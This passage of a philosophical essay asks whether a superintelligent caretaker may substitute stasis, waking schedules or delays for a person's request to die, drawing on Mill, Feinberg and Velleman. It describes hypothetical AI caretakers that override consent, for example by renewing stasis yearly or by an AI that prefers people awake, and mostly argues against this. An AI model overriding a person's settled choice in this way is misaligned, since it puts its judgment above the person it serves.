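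Doubling the length of each sleep limits unwanted wakings to about 20 in the first million years. But the schedule never ends, whereas a waiting period whose intervals keep halving must. If Edith can choose death whenever she wakes, she will probably do so the first time, after one unwanted day. If she can't, repeating her request leads only to a longer sleep and another waking. The caretaker could agree beforehand to grant her request the third time she repeats it. If she never wavered, she would die about seven years after going to sleep, having been awake for three days.

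## Whether a substitute respects a person's choice or evades it

A schedule of sleeps that ends in death would satisfy some people who ask to die and frustrate others, because they may want different things from death. A patient in severe pain may want her suffering to end and would gladly live if the caretaker could cure her. A healthy man who is tired of being conscious may want no more experiences and not care what happens to his body, while Edith wants her life to be finished.

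The caretaker can tell these requests apart by asking whether the person would want to wake if everything that troubles them now were gone, and whether endless storage would be as good to them as death. The patient would want to wake. The tired man would not, but he would accept endless storage, while Edith would not want to wake or be stored.

| Substitute | An end to suffering | No more experience | A finished life |
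|---|---|---|---|
| Waiting while awake | Only if relief comes during the wait | Not until the wait ends | Not until the wait ends |
| A short stasis | While it lasts | While it lasts | No |
| Stasis until there is a cure | Yes | Until the person wakes | No |
| Stasis without end | Yes, but the person misses the life they wanted after a cure | Yes | Disputed |

A substitute evades a person's request if it satisfies a different one. If the caretaker offers Edith stasis and assures her that she will feel nothing, it has answered the tired man's request instead of hers. Similarly, if a woman wants to be talking to her sons when she dies and her doctors offer only sedation, they have answered the request of the patient in pain.

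Many people will have more than one reason for asking to die. Someone in pain may also say that her life is complete, and the pain may be why she thinks so. The caretaker should treat the pain first, because any reason that doesn't depend on the pain will still be there afterwards.

### The dilemma of waking

Suppose the caretaker puts Edith into stasis instead of letting her die. If it never wakes her, she experiences nothing, just as she would in death. The caretaker gains nothing from being able to wake her and might as well have granted her request. If it does wake her, it brings her back to a life she asked to leave.

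Even if the caretaker says it has not yet decided whether to wake Edith, it might still override her choice. The power to wake her is valuable because of that possibility, even if the caretaker never uses it, just as fire insurance is worth having even if the house never burns down. If the caretaker expects to wake five in every hundred people like Edith, it cannot truthfully tell any of them that it has granted their request.

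The caretaker might also reply that Edith will be glad to be back. Arneson, in *Joel Feinberg and the Justification of Hard Paternalism*, explains why this does not remove the objection. Feinberg was a legal philosopher who opposed criminal laws that override people's voluntary choices for their own good. On his view, an interference overrides someone if it goes against what they want at the time, even if they later approve of it. Arneson's example is a group of young adults who take up smoking because it suits their self-image, although they know that older people tend to regret it. A ban would still override their choice, even if it protected their older selves.

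The smokers will have had decades to change by the time they regret smoking, whereas Edith would wake with the values she had when she fell asleep. If she were glad at once, she would be judging as much the same person who had asked to die. Burri mentions a theory of Jeff McMahan's that people's reasons to care about their future selves depend partly on how closely connected they are to them psychologically. Stasis leaves that connection almost intact, so on this theory a good life after waking, though she had not agreed to it, would matter more to Edith than one she reached after centuries awake.

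Arneson himself thinks it can be right to override people's choices. A seat-belt law barely affects a person's control over her own life, while a theocracy takes over nearly all of it. He argues that a slight interference may be justified when the stakes for the person's own good are enormous. This is probably the best argument for waking Edith. A single day awake, after which she could die, might be a small imposition for a chance at centuries she would value.

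But the caretaker would then have to admit that it was overriding her. The argument also applies only to a waking that she can leave. And the imposition may not be small to her, because if she wants her life to be over, every waking means it isn't.

### Consent, news and a final refusal

Edith could agree to the waking terms before she loses consciousness, as Donaldson did. The caretaker would then be keeping an agreement when it woke her. How much her agreement is worth depends on what else she could have chosen.

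*Voluntariness and Assumptions of Risk*, a chapter of Feinberg's *Harm to Self* (1986), describes a prisoner who has served nine years of a fifty-year sentence. The authorities offer to cut the sentence to ten years if he spends twelve months as a subject in a dangerous medical experiment, and he agrees. His agreement is not voluntary by the standards of ordinary life, because the prospect of forty-one more years in prison puts almost as much pressure on him as a gunman's threat would. It may still be voluntary by the standards of prison life, provided nobody has threatened or misled him. Feinberg thinks the right standard depends on why we are asking.

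A caretaker that refuses to let Edith die and then offers her stasis is in the position of the prison authorities. It created the restriction, so it can't treat the restriction as given when it judges her consent. Unless she could have chosen death, her agreement doesn't show that she prefers stasis to death.

Edith also cannot withdraw her agreement while she is unconscious. In *On Liberty* (1859), John Stuart Mill wrote that people should perhaps have some freedom to withdraw from any agreement that isn't about money. He also reported the philosopher Wilhelm von Humboldt's view that agreements involving personal relations or services should never be legally binding beyond a limited time. A time limit would partly make up for Edith's inability to change her mind. She could agree to terms that lapse after 100 years, and say beforehand whether she should then wake or die. If she chose death,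 and could have had it at once, the caretaker would be granting her request after spending 100 years, with her permission, looking for a reason to wake her.

An agreement to wake a person only for news they have specified suits the patient in pain, who can name a cure, better than Edith, who has no news to name. If she leaves the list empty, the caretaker is never allowed to wake her and gains nothing by keeping her revivable. A vague entry would leave the caretaker to decide whether to wake her.

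Feinberg's discussion of how people describe actions shows a further problem with vague terms. Someone can do something voluntarily under a brief description but not under a fuller one. Edith may agree to "waking for important news" without agreeing to "waking among strangers to hear about a discovery in physics". If she never considered the fuller description, she has not consented to what the caretaker does.

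A right to final death after a set number of refusals has the advantage of limiting the wait. If Edith freely accepts the schedule and the caretaker keeps to it, she has agreed to a delay that includes sleep. The caretaker should not tell her that the first sleep is the death she asked for. The terms must also define a refusal. If she wakes, looks around and asks to go back to sleep, she may mean that she still wants to die. A caretaker that counts only formal requests could record this as a choice of more stasis, and she might never reach the required number of refusals.

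### Mill's bridge and Feinberg's rule

Consent solves much of the dilemma, but a caretaker may sometimes have good reason to hold a person briefly without it. Mill imagined someone about to cross a bridge known to be unsafe. He thought that if there was no time to warn the person, a bystander could seize him and turn him back without any real infringement of his liberty, because liberty means doing what one desires and "he does not desire to fall into the river".

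If the crossing is only risky, Mill thought the bystander should warn the walker and then let him decide. He made exceptions for children, delirious people, and anyone too excited or absorbed to reflect properly.

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry on paternalism describes a man about to cross a damaged bridge. He speaks only Japanese, and nobody can warn him. A soft paternalist would stop him to find out whether he knows about the damage. If he does know, and wants to die, the soft paternalist must let him cross. A hard paternalist believes that it may sometimes be right to stop him even then.

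Feinberg, who defended the soft view, added that a choice must be more voluntary the more irrevocable the harm it risks. If a bystander wrongly judges that someone chose a reversible harm voluntarily, the damage may be repairable, but nobody can correct that mistake after a death. He also thought the standard should rise with the gravity and probability of the harm. These rules can conflict. Death may be hardly a harm at all for an old patient in terrible pain from an incurable illness, so Feinberg would accept a lower standard for her than for a depressed young person. But since all deaths are equally irrevocable, the standard should never fall below a certain level.

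The check must test whether the choice is really the person's own, and Feinberg denies that it should test whether the choice is wise. The caretaker may be strict with Edith because death is final, but not because it thinks a healthy person of 412 ought to want more life. That would replace her judgement of what is worthwhile with its own.

The check also requires the caretaker to tell people about alternatives. Feinberg argues that if someone takes a great risk without knowing of a safer way to reach the same goal, the choice is less voluntary than it seemed. So the caretaker must tell the patient in pain that she could stay in stasis until there is a cure before it can treat her request to die as fully voluntary. If a person learns of the safer way and keeps to the original choice, even for reasons they cannot fully explain, Feinberg says the soft paternalist must let them proceed, unless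 the preference is so bizarre that it suggests general irrationality.

A simple calculation suggests how long a check might take. Suppose that half of all requests to die are voluntary enough, and the rest come from confusion, pressure or a despair that would lift. An interview passes 90% of the voluntary requests and 30% of the others. If errors in different interviews are independent, the chance that a request is voluntary rises from 50% to 75% after it passes one interview, 90% after two and 96% after three. A caretaker that wanted to be 95% sure before allowing a death would need the request to pass three interviews.

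A standard of 99.9% would take seven passes in a row. Because a person with a voluntary request would occasionally have a bad interview, they would need nine or ten interviews on average. Even at one a month, to give moods time to change, that would take less than a year. The caretaker would have to wait forever only if it demanded certainty, and under Feinberg's rule a choice just has to be voluntary *enough*.

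Once Edith's request has met the standard, the finality of death cannot justify renewing the delay either, because her death would be no more final in ten years than it is today. New evidence of confusion or pressure would be a reason to renew it.

The rule gives little support for using stasis to delay, because nobody can interview a sleeping person. It supports keeping Edith awake and talking to her. A short sleep might help someone who is too exhausted or agitated to reflect, which is one of the states Mill made an exception for, but the check would begin only when that person woke.

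A caretaker could also use Feinberg's rule as a shortcut. Because stasis is reversible, a person needs to meet a lower standard to enter it than to die. In the interview example, the caretaker might accept 75% for a year's stasis, which takes a single pass. That is reasonable if the caretaker will wake the person after a year and let them reconsider. If it expects never to wake them, the higher standard should apply, because their loss will be as permanent as death.

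In *Hard Cases for the Harm Principle*, which reprints part of a 1971 article, Feinberg held that observers must always presume a wish to die is nonvoluntary until someone shows otherwise. By 1986 he had come to think that people's motives vary so much that observers who know only that someone intends to die are probably not entitled to presume anything about whether the choice is voluntary. He still thought they could intervene to find out, because so much is at stake. On this later view, the caretaker can hold Edith while it checks whether her choice is voluntary, without first assuming that she is confused. It can also immediately stop and help a person in crisis.

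### When the caretaker can foresee a change of mind

A superintelligence might claim to know that Edith will love her life again in thirty years. Whether this entitles it to hold her in stasis depends on what kind of mistake she would be making by choosing to die.

Feinberg separates factual mistakes from mistakes about one's own values. If Edith misjudges what matters most to her, and nobody has misled or pressured her, she is entitled to make that mistake. But a factual mistake can make a choice nonvoluntary, even if the person refuses to give it up. Feinberg imagines a walker who reads the warning sign, calls it a lie and sets off across the bridge. Feinberg would still stop him, because the walker has not chosen to fall.

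Feinberg requires something close to certain knowledge before anyone may interfere with a person's choice. In his example, an inventor, Dr Brink, has spent ten years designing a pair of wings and wants to test them himself. Most other scientists think he is wrong, but nobody knows for sure. Feinberg thinks Brink has a right to make his own scientific mistake. A superintelligence could reach near-certainty more often than a group of scientists, so under this test it could interfere more often than people can.

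If Edith wants to die because she believes that nothing will ever interest her again, the forecast contradicts her reason, and she is like the walker who denies that the bridge is unsafe. But she may accept the forecast and still want her life to end here. The broken bridge would keep the walker from reaching the other side, as he wants to, whereas Edith's death would not defeat any aim she has now. The forecast is only that her later self would approve of having been held, and on Feinberg's view, as Arneson explains it, that does not make her present choice any less her own.

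### Options that harm the people who have them

J. David Velleman's *Against the Right to Die* argues that offering patients a choice can harm them even if they never choose wrongly. Velleman believes that some people should receive help to die, but he opposes treating this as a right.

He builds on work by the economist Thomas Schelling and the philosopher Gerald Dworkin. A night cashier is safer if he cannot open the shop's safe, because robbers then have no reason to threaten him. If he can open it and a robber points a gun at him, he is right to open it, but he would have been better off without the option. A dinner invitation is a milder case. Before it arrives, the guest is absent by default, and afterwards she can be absent only by declining. She may sensibly accept and still wish nobody had asked her.

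According to Velleman, once a patient is offered death, he can no longer stay alive by default. Friends and relatives may begin to see his survival as his own choice, and so one he can be asked to justify. If he is ill and dependent, he may expect them to find his reasons weak. He may then fear losing their respect, and with it the relationships that make his life worth living. He could rationally choose death, although he would have been best off if nobody had offered it.

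Stasis could do the same harm if the caretaker offered it to people who had not asked to die. Suppose a sick man's care exhausts his daughter. If she hinted that he should die, he could reply that this was too much to ask. He would find it harder to say that about a sleep that ends when there is a cure. Velleman observes that allowing someone to do us a favour can be almost the same as asking for it. Stasis would look like a much smaller favour than death, so more people might feel obliged to accept it.

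The offer affects Edith differently, because she has already asked to die. To die, she must now refuse reversible stasis as well as more life, and her daughter may ask why she won't simply try stasis. She might accept it to avoid the argument, even though she would have preferred never to receive the offer. She can also infer from the offer that the caretaker thinks she may be wrong. Asking first whether she wants to hear about alternatives would not help, since Velleman points out that asking about an offer usually has the same effect as making it.

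Feinberg's rule requires the caretaker to mention stasis to a person who asks to die, while Velleman's argument gives it a reason not to. Feinberg has the better case for people who have already asked to die, because they have raised the question themselves and silence could deprive a patient in pain of the cured life she wants. But the caretaker can heed Velleman's warning by telling each person privately, once, and letting them decline without giving a reason, since much of the harm he describes comes from other people seeing that someone has a choice. People who have not asked to die should not receive a personal offer of stasis.

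Velleman would let doctors decide whether to offer help to die, and let them refuse patients who ask for it, because he doubts that any general rule could identify the people whom the offer would harm. A superintelligent caretaker might be able to judge each case. But if it could withhold death whenever it saw fit, nobody could be sure of being able to die later, and waiting would lose the option value that depends on that assurance.

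Velleman also says he would not use this argument if he believed that people had a moral right to end their lives. In the abstract of the original 1992 version, he proposes only that doctors should perhaps be permitted to help, without patients having a right to that help. Feinberg leaned towards a right to end one's life. In *Legal Paternalism* (1971), he preferred to read Mill as holding that each person owns their life and may end it if they truly choose to and the choice does not directly affect others. Someone who accepts that view can agree that the option harms some people and still think the caretaker must provide it.

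The option also helps people. *An Institutional Right to Die*, a reply to Velleman, cites Maynard, a woman with untreatable brain cancer who qualified under Oregon's law. She wrote that having the choice gave her "a sense of peace". Velleman accepts that some patients rightly welcome the option, and his argument does not depend on denying it. Neither side has measured how many people the option comforts and how many it burdens.

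### Is endless stasis the same as death?

The ancient Greek philosopher Epicurus argued that death is nothing to us because it is never present while we exist. He also thought that all good and bad lie in sensation, so a state without sensation cannot be bad for anyone. If he was right, endless stasis and death are equally harmless to Edith, and a caretaker might conclude that she has no grounds for complaint if it stores her instead of letting her die.

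But the argument gives the caretaker no reason to prefer stasis. If the two are the same to Edith, death is no worse for her than stasis, and death is what she asked for. The argument also removes the caretaker's reason for delay, because if death cannot be bad for anyone, a premature death is not a harm. A caretaker cannot consistently worry about depriving Edith of future years and use Epicurus to dismiss her objection to stasis.

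The deprivation account of death, which Burri adopts, avoids that inconsistency because it counts the loss of good years as a harm. But it too treats endless stasis and death as equal, so any difference between them must lie in something other than the experiences Edith has or misses.

One candidate is an interest that can be met or thwarted without her knowing. Suppose a man leaves his house to a friend and the executor secretly burns the will. The man never finds out, but many people would say the executor has wronged him. Edith, too, wants something to be true whether or not she knows it, namely that her life ended when she chose. Whether endless stasis makes it true depends on how firmly the caretaker has ruled out waking her. If the caretaker could wake her but never does, her life could have resumed at any time. To rule that out, the caretaker would have to give up the power to wake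 her, and keeping that power was its only reason for choosing stasis over death.

Stasis also changes the position of the people Edith leaves behind. Her daughter could mourn her if she died, but if Edith is in stasis and her daughter may ask the caretaker to wake her, the daughter may feel every year she doesn't ask that she is choosing her mother's absence. Velleman's point about defaults applies to her as well, because that absence is no longer simply something she has to live with. Other relatives might find comfort in the possibility of Edith's return, so this difference does not always count against stasis.

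Their wishes matter but do not decide what happens to Edith. Mill thought that when people build their plans around someone's promises, as husbands and wives do, that person has obligations she must weigh before leaving, but these do not require her to stay whatever the cost to her own happiness. Edith may owe her daughter a conversation and time to prepare, but on Mill's view she would not owe it to her to stay in stasis indefinitely.

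Storage also leaves Edith exposed to whoever controls it. They could wake her, copy her or change her terms, and she couldn't stop them. If she died instead, nobody could do any of this once the information in her brain was gone. If there is a one-in-a-thousand chance each year that control passes to someone who ignores her terms, the chance that this happens within 1,000 years is about 63%. A caretaker that promises never to wake her is therefore also promising that its successors won't, which it may be unable to guarantee.

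Mill's discussion of slavery suggests that this exposure matters even if no one abuses it. He thought the law should not enforce a contract in which someone sells himself as a slave, partly because the seller gives up all future use of his freedom in a single act. That reason seems to count against a voluntary death too. But Mill added that we can presume a situation suits people who stay in it voluntarily, and that we cannot presume this of a slave. Edith in stasis is also under someone else's control and cannot choose whether to remain, whereas after death she is not in any situation. So the part of Mill's argument about being in another's power counts more heavily against stasis without an exit than against death.

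### The cases compared

The table applies four questions to the cases. The answers are based on each arrangement's rules or its author's description, and a case can do well on one question and badly on another. For example, the law imposes waiting periods, but they end. Donaldson wanted preservation but could not know when or whether it would end.

| Case | Does the person consent to the substitute? | Does an exit remain? | Who sets the waking? | Does the delay end? |
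|---|---|---|---|---|
| Burri's patient, waiting with an exit | Yes | Yes | Nobody; she stays awake | Yes, when she has the news or chooses to stop |
| Stasis that the caretaker renews every year | To the first sleep, but not to each renewal | No | The caretaker | Not by any decision to let her die |
| An AI that maximises human power | Her consent makes no direct difference | Not for someone likely to use it | The AI, which prefers her awake | No |
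| Waiting periods in assisted-dying laws | No; the law requires them | Yes, if she still qualifies after the wait | Nobody; she stays awake | Yes, after a fixed time |
| Respite sedation | Yes | Only where the law allows assisted dying | The doctors and the patient, beforehand | Yes, at the agreed time |
| Continuous deep sedation until death | Yes, if she is capable | Death follows from the disease | Nobody plans one | Yes, when she dies |
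| Donaldson's preservation | Yes | Not during storage | People in the future | Only if revival becomes possible or storage fails |
| Storage in Banks's Culture | Yes | Yes, since nothing is compulsory | The sleeper, beforehand | It depends on the terms the sleeper chose |
| Doubling sleeps, with death at the third request | Yes, if she could have chosen death at once | Yes, at the third waking | The schedule she agreed to | Yes, after about seven years |
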